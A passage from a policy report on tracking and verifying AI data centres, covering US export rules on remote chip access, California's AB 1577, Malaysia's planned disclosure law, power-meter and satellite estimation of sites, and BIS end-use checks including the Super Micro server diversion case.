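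It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre, but it probably approved few, if any. The agency expected about ten applications. An approval would have added a named company to a public list, with the type of authorisation in a separate column. The entries in the list published with the rule, such as AMD's Chinese subsidiary, came from the older scheme, since the new one had only opened that day. A National Law Review (2026) summary of the scheme's removal offers compliance advice to several kinds of company but none to data centres losing an approval, which is weak evidence that few or none had one.

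In January 2025 BIS revised the scheme through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added a "universal" status that let a company use its approval in several countries. According to the conditions reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company with this status had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. A similar duty would help a register of movable equipment, since officials would learn of a move in time to ask questions about it.

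BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations. Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, noted in its mid-year review that the formal repeal had still not happened. BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed the Data Center Validated End User scheme at the same time, but left the older Validated End User scheme in place.

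### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in data centres elsewhere. Southeast Asian countries became large importers of the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also ended the approval scheme, is meant to stop such rentals above a certain size unless BIS licenses them.

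A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, restricted customers with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The rule adds up the TPP of all the chips those customers can use. A restricted customer is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

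The threshold is low. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) converts it into 758 H100s, or five racks of 72 B200s. That would be five of Millrace's 140 racks and about 0.75 of its 21 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule had let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold, although it counted shipments rather than access.

The threshold depends on who is using the chips, so a site's size doesn't show whether it applies. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had pointed exporters towards data centres above 10 megawatts, a size an official could check against a power contract. To learn who is renting five racks at Millrace, the official would need Corran's customer list and the names of the customers' owners.

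Splitting chips between linked data centres does not avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes "linked data centers" as sites networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including through digital links. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each have 6.3 million TPP apiece, which is below the 12 million threshold, but together they exceed it. A register with one row per address would need another field to record which sites are linked.

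The rule has four main duties that bear on what BIS knows about a site:

| Duty | Who must act | When | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to supply a data centre | Supplier of chips or servers | Before supplying it, if the supplier knows of restricted use | Nothing, unless the supplier applies |
| Licence to continue existing services | Data centre | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 | Which providers have come forward |
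| Licence after a change in use | Owner, operator or other party making the transfer | Before restricted use begins | One kind of change, if the party applies |
| Report on unlicensed deliveries to US-headquartered companies in five countries | Exporter, re-exporter or party making a transfer | First business day of the next month | Who received which chips, and when |

Only the monthly reports give BIS a steady supply of new information. The licence to supply a data centre depends most heavily on the supplier's knowledge, and BIS has tried to make it harder for suppliers to claim ignorance. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of restricted use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If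 the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

That presumption is a useful model for a registry because it gives the data centre a reason to answer. But the supplier keeps the answers, and although BIS can ask to see them, it doesn't receive a list of data centres and their customers. The answers also go out of date. If a supplier checks Millrace's customers in January and a new tenant arrives in March, the supplier may not find out until Corran orders more chips, which could be years later.

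To fill this gap, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence if a data centre starts giving restricted customers access above the threshold after the chips have arrived. Suppliers must warn customers about this requirement when they deliver chips without a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

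This duty resembles Norway's duty to report changes, but it covers far fewer of them. If Corran shut Millrace or handed it to another operator, nobody would have to tell BIS under this duty so long as the restricted use stayed below the threshold. The duty also relies on the operator to recognise what its customers are doing. The rule covers indirect access, so a data centre may need a licence because a customer in Germany, for example, trains models for a Chinese company. The operator may not know that the Chinese company exists.

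There is also some doubt about whether BIS has the authority to regulate access this way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra powers.

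### The 90-day deadline and the monthly reports

Data centres that were already serving restricted customers before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, or they "face future export restrictions". Applying within that period is not enough. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the "significant volume" of compute that triggers the deadline, though the law firm thinks it reasonable to expect a threshold of 12 million TPP.

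The deadline could work as a one-off census of these providers, but some of them have a strong reason not to take part. BIS now says a 2023 rule has always required a licence for chips supplied to a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the compute. It advises companies that broke the rule to disclose the violation. If a data centre in Malaysia has rented most of its chips to a Chinese company since 2024, applying for a licence could expose it and its suppliers to penalties for the past two years. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". Either way, an authority that wants honest declarations would do better to offer some protection to companies that come forward.

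The monthly reports under section 743.10 come from a different part of the rule. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because it considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips without a licence if the supplier reports each transaction. The report names the parties, their ultimate parents and any other end users, and gives the destination, product, TPP, quantity and date.

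If a supplier delivered 2,000 B200s to an American cloud company in Malaysia on 10 December 2026, BIS should have the report by 4 January 2027. No other American rule in force gives BIS such prompt and detailed information about where chips are going without a licence application.

The reports are still a record of deliveries, which BIS could easily mistake for a record of sites. The report would be the same whether the 2,000 chips were running, broken or waiting in a warehouse for a grid connection. If the cloud company moved them to another of its buildings in Malaysia, the entry might never change, because it isn't clear that a move within one company counts as a new transaction. The reports also omit chips that arrived before November. To turn the reports into a register, BIS would need something like the half-yearly inventories it has just abolished.

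The second National Law Review article explains that the rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Texas, and the rule would not require the data centre to report it.

### California's AB 1577

A bill pending in Congress would require annual reports from data centres above 50 megawatts. California already has a reporting law, AB 1577, which Governor Newsom signed on 21 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the EU scheme, it came from energy policy. Reports under the California law go to the state's Energy Commission, which will publish anonymous totals every year and use the data to forecast electricity demand.

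The law covers data centres with an electrical capacity of at least 10 megawatts, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy's legislative tracking page, *AB 1577* (2026). An earlier version set the threshold at 500 kilowatts of IT power, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. The enacted threshold measures total capacity instead. With the 1.4 overhead factor used for Millrace, it equals about 7.1 megawatts of IT power, about 14 times the earlier threshold.

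A 7-megawatt hall can hold roughly 3,400 B200s at Millrace's power draw, so sizeable AI clusters could fall below the threshold. The law also has no clause on adding up the capacity of neighbouring buildings, so an operator with three 8-megawatt buildings on one campus might argue that each is a separate, exempt data centre, unless the Energy Commission treats them as a single facility. Publicly owned facilities and publicly funded research facilities are exempt whatever their size.

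The law places the reporting duty on the "owner or operator", which it defines as whoever oversees daily operations for the entire facility, regardless of who rents space or equipment there. This definition effectively describes the operator. It should usually produce one responsible party per site, which avoids the multiple registrations possible in Norway, but the building's owner may not be recorded at all. The earlier version would have recorded both the owner and the operator.

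Operators will have to file a report when a site receives power and again after any substantive change. They will give the site's name, address, contact details, floor area, expected peak demand and the month it began operating. An operator that reports when the power comes on may not yet have a start date. Some will probably enter the date the power arrived instead, which will make their sites look active too early.

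At least once a year, operators must also report the site's maximum load, installed IT capacity, energy use and PUE, normally broken down by month. The monthly figures are an improvement on the EU's annual ones. If Millrace were in California and typically used about 15,000 megawatt-hours a month, a fall to 500 in August would show roughly when the site stopped, whereas an annual total would only look somewhat low. As with the EU's figures, someone would still have to check the monthly figures against the electricity supplier's records.

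No item on the list concerns chips, so Corran would have nothing new to report after the swap of B200s for H100s described earlier. A new operator would count as a change, because the form includes the operator's name and contact details. The law does not require a notice when a site closes, so the Energy Commission would have to infer a closure from a missing report or very low energy use.

Complete information on California's existing data centres may be slow to appear. The state's law requires basic details when a site receives power, and a site that opened in 2022 passed that point long ago. Unlike Norway's rules and Finland's bill, the law sets no deadline for existing sites, though the Energy Commission could set one.

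AB 1577 sets no penalty for failing to report or reporting false information, and it does not give the Energy Commission power to inspect. The commission may be able to use powers from other laws. It could also use grid connection requests to check entries and look for missing sites, as Finland's agency might, because the peak demand operators report must match those requests.

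## Checking activity from outside: Malaysia's electricity data and Epoch AI's satellite images

Operators fill in the forms for all of these registers, so an official who doubts an entry needs evidence from somebody else. Electricity suppliers hold meter readings for nearly every data centre, and satellite companies sell images of almost any site. Malaysia wants to use electricity figures to check what happens to imported AI chips. Epoch AI combines images with permits to estimate how big a data centre is and whether it is running.

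### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects were running. He also announced a law that would make operators disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026), the government also wants to know each site's location and which operator and large cloud company are behind it, and would keep monitoring projects after approving them.

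Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and re-exported them. Six days later, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had broken American rules in this way, and would need to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone. The ministry suspects a problem but has no record of which chips arrived and where they are now.

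The plan soon became narrower. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said this was understandable because most operators have signed confidentiality agreements and colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the computing. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

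Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Johari did not say whether operators would have to list chip models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. Serial numbers matter because operators could easily use borrowed chips to match a declared count. If two operators each declare 10,000 GPUs, an inspector who visits them a month apart could count the same 10,000 twice.

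It is also unclear what Johari meant by "running". Lianhe Zaobao's *马国去年至今批准建设27个数据中心* reports that a government task force set up in February 2025 has approved 27 projects, of which one is in operation. The same article cites the research firm BMI, which counts 125 data centres in operation and 26 under construction. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) gives 143 projects approved between 2021 and June 2025, more than the 117 that Johari counted over a year later. Some of these differences probably come from counting campuses in one list and buildings in another, or from counting different kinds of approval. Without a published standard for what counts as operational, readers can't tell whether the 55 include a site with one working hall out of five.

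A site can also stop running without the government finding out. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave the example of a flood damaging a data centre and said no mechanism currently requires the operator to notify anyone.

### Charging for reserved power

Malaysia has approved much more electricity for data centres than it expects them to use. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) reports that projects had approval for 12.3 gigawatts by August, while the government forecasts a peak demand of 8.39 gigawatts by 2030. At that peak, nearly a third of the approved capacity would be unused.

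Data centres that already have power also use much less than they asked for. In June 2025 they drew 603 megawatts, 47% of the 1,276 they had declared. The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite* gives 850 megawatts for all of 2025, or 55% of approved capacity. Low use is partly normal because new sites fill up gradually. But the Energy Commission, Malaysia's electricity regulator, found signs of speculative applications when it compared the requests with customer commitments and actual consumption.

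Malaysia already penalises data centres that use much less electricity than they declare. According to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026), operators declare their demand for each year and must use at least 85% of it during the first four years. Otherwise they pay RM8.50 (about $2.07) a month for each kilowatt of shortfall. If the shortfall is measured from the 85% minimum, a data centre that declares 100 megawatts and uses 50 would be 35,000 kilowatts short and pay about RM300,000 ($72,000) a month.

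However, a project that has fallen behind can presumably avoid most of this penalty by declaring a low figure for the year. Johari's newer plan would prevent this by billing operators for all the capacity they book. In his example, an operator that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. He did not give a rate. The aim is to stop operators from booking power one to three years before they need it.

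The charge should help keep a register accurate because it gives developers a reason to give up reservations for stalled projects. Power is scarce, so without a charge, a developer that has lost its financing or main customer has no reason to give up its reservation, since the project might revive or somebody might buy it. If the developer has to pay every month while the site earns nothing, it will keep the reservation only if the project has a decent chance of going ahead. Giving up the reservation frees the power for someone else and leaves the electricity supplier with a dated record, which officials could use to remove the "planned" entry or mark it as suspended.

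Finland's proposed law would fine developers who fail to report an abandoned project, but only if officials noticed and ordered them to report. Under Malaysia's plan, developers would be billed every month, whether or not officials were watching. A shell company with no assets might not pay, but its unpaid bills would also give officials a reason to look at the project.

Usage thresholds can, however, distort the electricity data that officials want to rely on. Official statements describe the 85% as a share of declared maximum demand, which utilities usually measure as the highest half-hour of the month, so an operator might meet the target by running everything at full power for half an hour. An operator wouldn't waste power all month to avoid the existing penalty. A kilowatt of constant load uses about 730 kilowatt-hours a month, so wasting it would save money only if electricity cost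 less than 1.2 sen (about 0.3 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Officials checking whether a site is active should therefore look at its energy use over the month as well as its peak.

The new charge would also discourage companies from sending chips to China while pretending to use them in Malaysia, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but probably only very slightly. At the existing rate, ten megawatts of unused power would cost about $21,000 a month, while the servers that could have used that power are worth roughly $260 million by Epoch AI's cost estimates.

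### Ten thousand chips and a 5-megawatt reading

Suppose a Malaysian operator has declared 10,000 H100s and nothing else. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so there should be 1,250 servers. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* lists a peak demand of 10.2 kilowatts for its own eight-chip H100 server. The servers could then draw up to:

1,250 × 10.2 kW = 12.75 MW

With a PUE of 1.3, the whole site would draw up to 16.6 megawatts. That figure excludes network switches and other shared equipment, which would raise the maximum to 18.9 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's factor of 1.14.

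Real servers draw less than their rating, even when they are busy. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured one eight-chip H100 server while it trained image and language models. Its power draw peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rating, with the GPUs close to fully used. If every server at the site drew that much, the total would be 13.7 megawatts, again excluding shared equipment. An official who expected 16.6 megawatts would see a shortfall of about 3 megawatts even if every chip were present and busy.

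Now suppose the meter reads 5 megawatts. That is too low for normal full-time use, but there are many possible reasons.

| Explanation | Innocent? | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Installers are still unpacking the servers | Yes | Load rises from month to month, and the serial numbers on the crates match the import records |
| The servers are on but have few customers | Yes | The racks are full, and load jumps when the operator runs a test job |
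| A fault has shut down part of the hall | Yes | Load dropped suddenly, and the operator has repair records |
| Some chips are in the operator's other declared building | Probably | The other building's inventory and meter account for them |
| On-site generators supply the rest | Perhaps | Fuel deliveries and generator logs match the missing power |
| Someone has shipped the chips abroad | No | Load fell and never recovered, the racks are empty, and freight records show a shipment |
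| The chips never reached the site | No | Load never rose, and nobody can produce delivery or installation records |
| The chips are running at an undeclared site | No | A new load of similar size has appeared elsewhere on the grid |

Past electricity readings would rule out several of these explanations before anyone visited. A site whose draw has climbed from 1 to 5 megawatts since its chips arrived appears to be filling up. If a site drew 13 megawatts until August and has drawn 5 since, it has lost either a large customer or its chips, and the customer's contract should show which. The readings should come from the electricity supplier rather than the operator's disclosures.

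An official could also ask the operator to run every server at full load for an hour. Ten thousand H100s should then draw around 14 megawatts or more. The test would quickly show whether a hall using little power contains idle servers or none, but it would interrupt customers, and an operator could cheat by switching on other equipment.

### What power can and can't rule out

Tom's Hardware objects that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from electricity use alone. The calculation depends on the chip model, the rest of the server, the cooling and how heavily the chips are used, and there may also be a long delay between importing chips and switching them on.

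The 5-megawatt example supports the objection. At a PUE of 1.3, about 3.85 megawatts reaches the computers. That power could be running 458 servers at 8.4 kilowatts each, which would hold about 3,700 chips, with the other 6,300 gone. It could also be running all 1,250 servers at an average of 3.1 kilowatts because their workload is light.

But the reading does rule out the possibility that all 10,000 chips are training a model at full power. If a site draws only 100 kilowatts for six months and has no generators of its own, it is not an active AI data centre, even if AI chips are stored there.

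A reading can also be too high for the declared equipment. If the meter showed 25 megawatts, the declared H100s and their network would account for at most 18.9 at a PUE of 1.3. Either the site would have undeclared equipment or its PUE would be above 1.7. Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data centre boom, allows a PUE of up to 1.8, so an official would need the site's actual PUE before drawing a conclusion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty, would also treat unusually high power use as a reason to inspect a site in person.

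Malaysia's narrower disclosure duty makes this check much weaker. The meter records power for everything in the building, but operators will declare only the GPUs under US export control, so unexplained power could be going to ordinary servers that nobody has to report. Those servers could also hide missing GPUs. If the hall has 10 megawatts of ordinary load and all 10,000 H100s are removed, the reading still looks plausible for a partly used AI site. The bill could fix this by requiring a separate meter for any hall with controlled chips, or by requiring operators to state how much power their other equipment uses.

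More detailed metering might also show what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site that declares inference but secretly runs a training job. In training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculating and exchanging results, so their power draw has a regular rhythm, at about 0.9 cycles per second in one of the paper's examples. Inference lacks that rhythm. An ordinary half-hourly meter would average the rhythm away, so the authority would need equipment that takes several readings a second. Even then, an operator can remove the signal by smoothing out power swings near that frequency. Companies such as Microsoft already smooth their power use to protect the grid, so smoothing alone wouldn't prove bad intent.

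Electricity data is least useful for finding small, undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for an authority to check one by one, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At these smaller sizes, large hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges also have steady loads. An operator can avoid the grid meter by generating its own power. The check also depends on the utility's cooperation.

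### How Epoch AI estimates a site from above

Satellite images don't require cooperation from the operator or the utility. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through news, company announcements and other databases, then looks for them in images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found likely buildings and confirmed them by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

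From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch's analysts look for a combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. They follow construction with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which are blurry but taken often enough to show roughly when builders cleared the land and put on the roof. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less let them identify the type of cooling and count the fans.

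The cooling equipment is the basis of the power estimate. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a site can't run more computers for long than it can cool. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's size and fans to the heat it can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

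Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than IT equipment, such as lights and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, for example, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually assumes that three gallons per minute remove about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the listed flow corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

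Permits also help show what an operator plans to build. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their capacity. That capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. Permit applications for gas turbines can include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

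Epoch estimates the chips last. Unless a company has disclosed them, the analysts infer the chip model from what the chip owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They then run the Millrace calculation backwards, from IT power to the number of chips. Any error in the power estimate carries over to the chip count, and the analysts may also have inferred the wrong model.

Epoch compares its estimates with other evidence where it can. For Abilene it had six estimates of the total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147.

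### How large the errors are

Where Epoch had another value for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. The model is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Further analysis suggested that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If Epoch estimates 100 megawatts, there is an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

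Identifying the wrong kind of equipment can cause a much larger error. When the analysts first applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. An authority adopting the method would need people who can recognise the hardware. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's public documentation doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

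Coverage is also limited, and adding sites has barely improved it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, when it had 86 sites. By December it had ten more sites but covered only 46%, probably because companies were installing chips elsewhere at the same time.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its buildings had far fewer cooling towers and so probably didn't hold powerful AI chips. Using the model, they estimated that the four remaining finished buildings, which had dense cooling, had a total of 286 megawatts of IT power.

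The analysts then looked for signs that the cooling was on. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a tower. In another, the fans had coloured "ghosts". A satellite camera can record different colours a moment apart, so a moving fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour. The analysts concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a log of the site, shows that a building can look almost finished long before it starts running. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers. On 5 March 2026 the towers were in place, but a crane was overhead and there was no vapour. On 12 May the fans were moving and cars were outside, so Epoch counted the building as operational. A registry that treated a complete structure as proof of operation would have been wrong for about a year.

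Evidence that a building has not started operating is weaker, because vapour is harder to see in warmer air and a fan may be off on a mild day. For Building 2, Epoch relied on a local government notice that the building had completed its acceptance filing around 23 September. Epoch allowed three more months to install servers and projected an opening on 22 December.

Other physical evidence broadly supports the power estimate. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch compared it with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and of the backup generators (230 megawatts). But the cooling model estimates only how much power the buildings could support. To estimate the power in use, Epoch multiplied that figure by about 76%, the reported share of occupied racks across the whole Horinger development area, and got 170 megawatts for the three running buildings.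 The images wouldn't show whether Huawei's own halls are fuller or emptier than that average.

The chip estimate is even less certain. Cottier and Bye estimate that the running buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on Huawei's sales at the time. Together they amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If Huawei had declared 50,000 or 120,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate couldn't have shown either figure to be false.

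### What the images leave out

Epoch's log for Horinger drew on seven high-resolution images, the latest from 20 August 2026. If Huawei had switched off a building in September, the entry would still have read "operational" when Epoch updated it in November. An electricity meter would have recorded the change the same day. An authority could order images more often, but each would still show only a single moment.

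Small sites are easy to miss. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply. The operator wouldn't need to clear land or build a substation, and might need to make few changes to the cooling. Even large sites don't always have visible cooling. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

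Reused buildings pose a similar problem because they lack the construction history that normally draws analysts' attention. Colossus 1 was easy to find because Musk talked about it and it needed a lot of power. A smaller AI operator that moved into an old factory or took over part of an ordinary data centre might not stand out. Epoch's database is a poor guide to such conversions because it mostly covers data centres that opened in 2024 or later.

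An image also can't show who operates a facility, though public records sometimes can. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* describes a tracker that combines Epoch's data with air permits, generator registrations and county land records, which list the registered owner of each plot. But the owner may be an investment fund, as at Abilene, and neither a permit nor a land record would change if Corran sold its hosting contract at Millrace.

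## Site checks under US export controls: Super Micro and Megaspeed

An official has to visit Millrace at some point, because meter readings and satellite images can't show whether Corran still runs it or which chips are in its racks. The US Commerce Department sends people around the world to check on foreign buyers of American goods. Two recent cases involving AI servers suggest that the result of a visit depends heavily on what the visitors test.

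### How an end-use check works

BIS calls these visits end-use checks. It can make one before it grants an export licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and the buyer is using them as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes five steps:

1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes a check.
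2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with help from the US embassy.
3. The officer goes to the place where the goods ended up and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the results and a recommended rating within five days, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. The specialist follows up on any rating that isn't favourable.

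| Rating | What it means | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules require | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | A place on an internal watch list, and an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | A place on the watch list, and possibly on the published Unverified List |

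"Unverified" covers a buyer who won't cooperate, a building the officer can't enter, goods nobody can account for and a business the officer can't find. A compute registry would need a rating like this. An inspector who finds a tyre warehouse at Unit 4 knows the address is wrong but doesn't know whether Corran lied or made a typing error. An "unverified" rating would let the registry deactivate the entry while it finds out, without accusing anyone.

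An end-use check concerns a particular export, whereas a registry inspection concerns a building. If BIS checks one delivery of servers to Millrace and rates it favourable, the rating does not cover the next delivery. The company also tends to know that the officer is coming, because American officials usually need somebody's consent to enter a building abroad. Asking for consent gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

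BIS told the auditors that it had only 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad, plus two agents who travelled from the United States. Its records show 2,988 checks over fiscal years 2022 and 2023. If those 14 people had made all of them, each would have made about two a week, with travel and paperwork to fit in as well. That might leave enough time to inspect a crate of machine parts, but not much to inspect a hall with 10,000 chips.

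### The 2026 audit

The auditors looked at 676 checks from those two years that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. The worry was that ordinary-looking companies in other countries were passing on American goods. The auditors did not look at checks on AI chips, but the weaknesses they found were mostly in how BIS chooses, records and follows up its checks, and those would matter for chips too.

BIS rated 544 of the 676 checks favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). Officers failed to complete a check more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation. These figures can't be used to estimate the share of buyers who cheat, because BIS picks its targets on suspicion.

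Specialists chose which shipments to check largely out of personal habit. BIS has a document that sets its priorities, but most of the eight specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about it or did not use it. They did much of the searching by hand, in spreadsheets with millions of rows, which a senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack. One searched for shipments up to 12 months old, and another went back five years. None had made a risk assessment for their region, and they kept no record of why they had picked one shipment over another.

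The auditors then examined 157 of the checks in detail. For 111 of them (71%), the case system lacked shipping records or other evidence. Specialists later produced additional documents for 79 of these, but found nothing for seven, not even the report of the visit. Some supervisors had therefore decided final ratings without seeing the photographs or invoices behind them.

The 71% is not a good estimate for all 676 checks. The 157 checks in the sample included every unfavourable and unverified one but only 25 of the 544 favourable ones, which the auditors selected by judgement. The audit therefore provides the least evidence about favourable ratings, which a registry would rely on more than the others.

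Follow-up was also poor. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to a watch list entry, and BIS made another 19 entries only after the auditors asked about them. BIS said an entry should take days, but the slowest took 706 days. In one case, an officer reported that a company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to go. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

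That company is about as clear an example of a non-existent site as an inspector is likely to find, but the visit achieved very little because of what happened afterwards. A registry could avoid this particular failure by automatically changing an entry's public status on the day it is rated "unverified". An official would then have to act to restore it.

### The agency's reply

BIS accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations, including better written procedures, training and a control to make sure supervisors confirm the follow-up. It rejected a cost study of automated tools because it was already working on such tools, which satisfied the auditors. It also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual plan.

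BIS had a better answer to the auditors' criticism that it checked less than 1% of exported items. It said that most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk. The share of high-risk shipments that BIS checks would be a more useful figure, but calculating it would require much the same assessment that BIS refused to do.

The agency also argued that its checks work because almost 20% of them were "non-favorable". That figure combines the 38 unfavourable checks with the 94 unverified ones. Only the 38, or just under 6% of all checks, found signs of a violation. Learning that a buyer can't be located is useful, but it doesn't show that officers can detect diversion at a company that lets them in and has something to show them.

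### Super Micro: what two inspections tested

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, posed as the final customer, and a logistics firm then repacked the servers and sent them to China.

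Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though some news reports treat the full $2.5 billion as diverted. Fortune (2026), drawing on the indictment, reports that Liaw urged an executive at Company-1 to hurry before new export restrictions due on 13 May.

Super Micro's own auditors inspected Company-1's stock in August 2025. A Commerce Department officer inspected it in December, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for the inspectors to see non-working replicas both times, in place of servers that had already gone to China.

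The replicas may not have fooled the Commerce officer. The Justice Department describes an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't give the result. It has security camera footage of the preparations. Super Micro's own audit was weaker in at least one respect. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports an allegation that a Super Micro auditor missed an inspection he should have attended because he was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense. A seller's auditors also have a conflict of interest, since their employer would like to keep the customer they are checking. Fortune reports that Company-1 was already Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue.

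Visitors to a warehouse can count boxes, open some of them and compare the labels with the sales records. These checks would catch a customer whose warehouse was empty, or one who had bought 1,000 servers but could show only 600. But they test only the outside of the equipment, which the customer has controlled since delivery, so someone who knows the right serial numbers could put matching labels on other machines.

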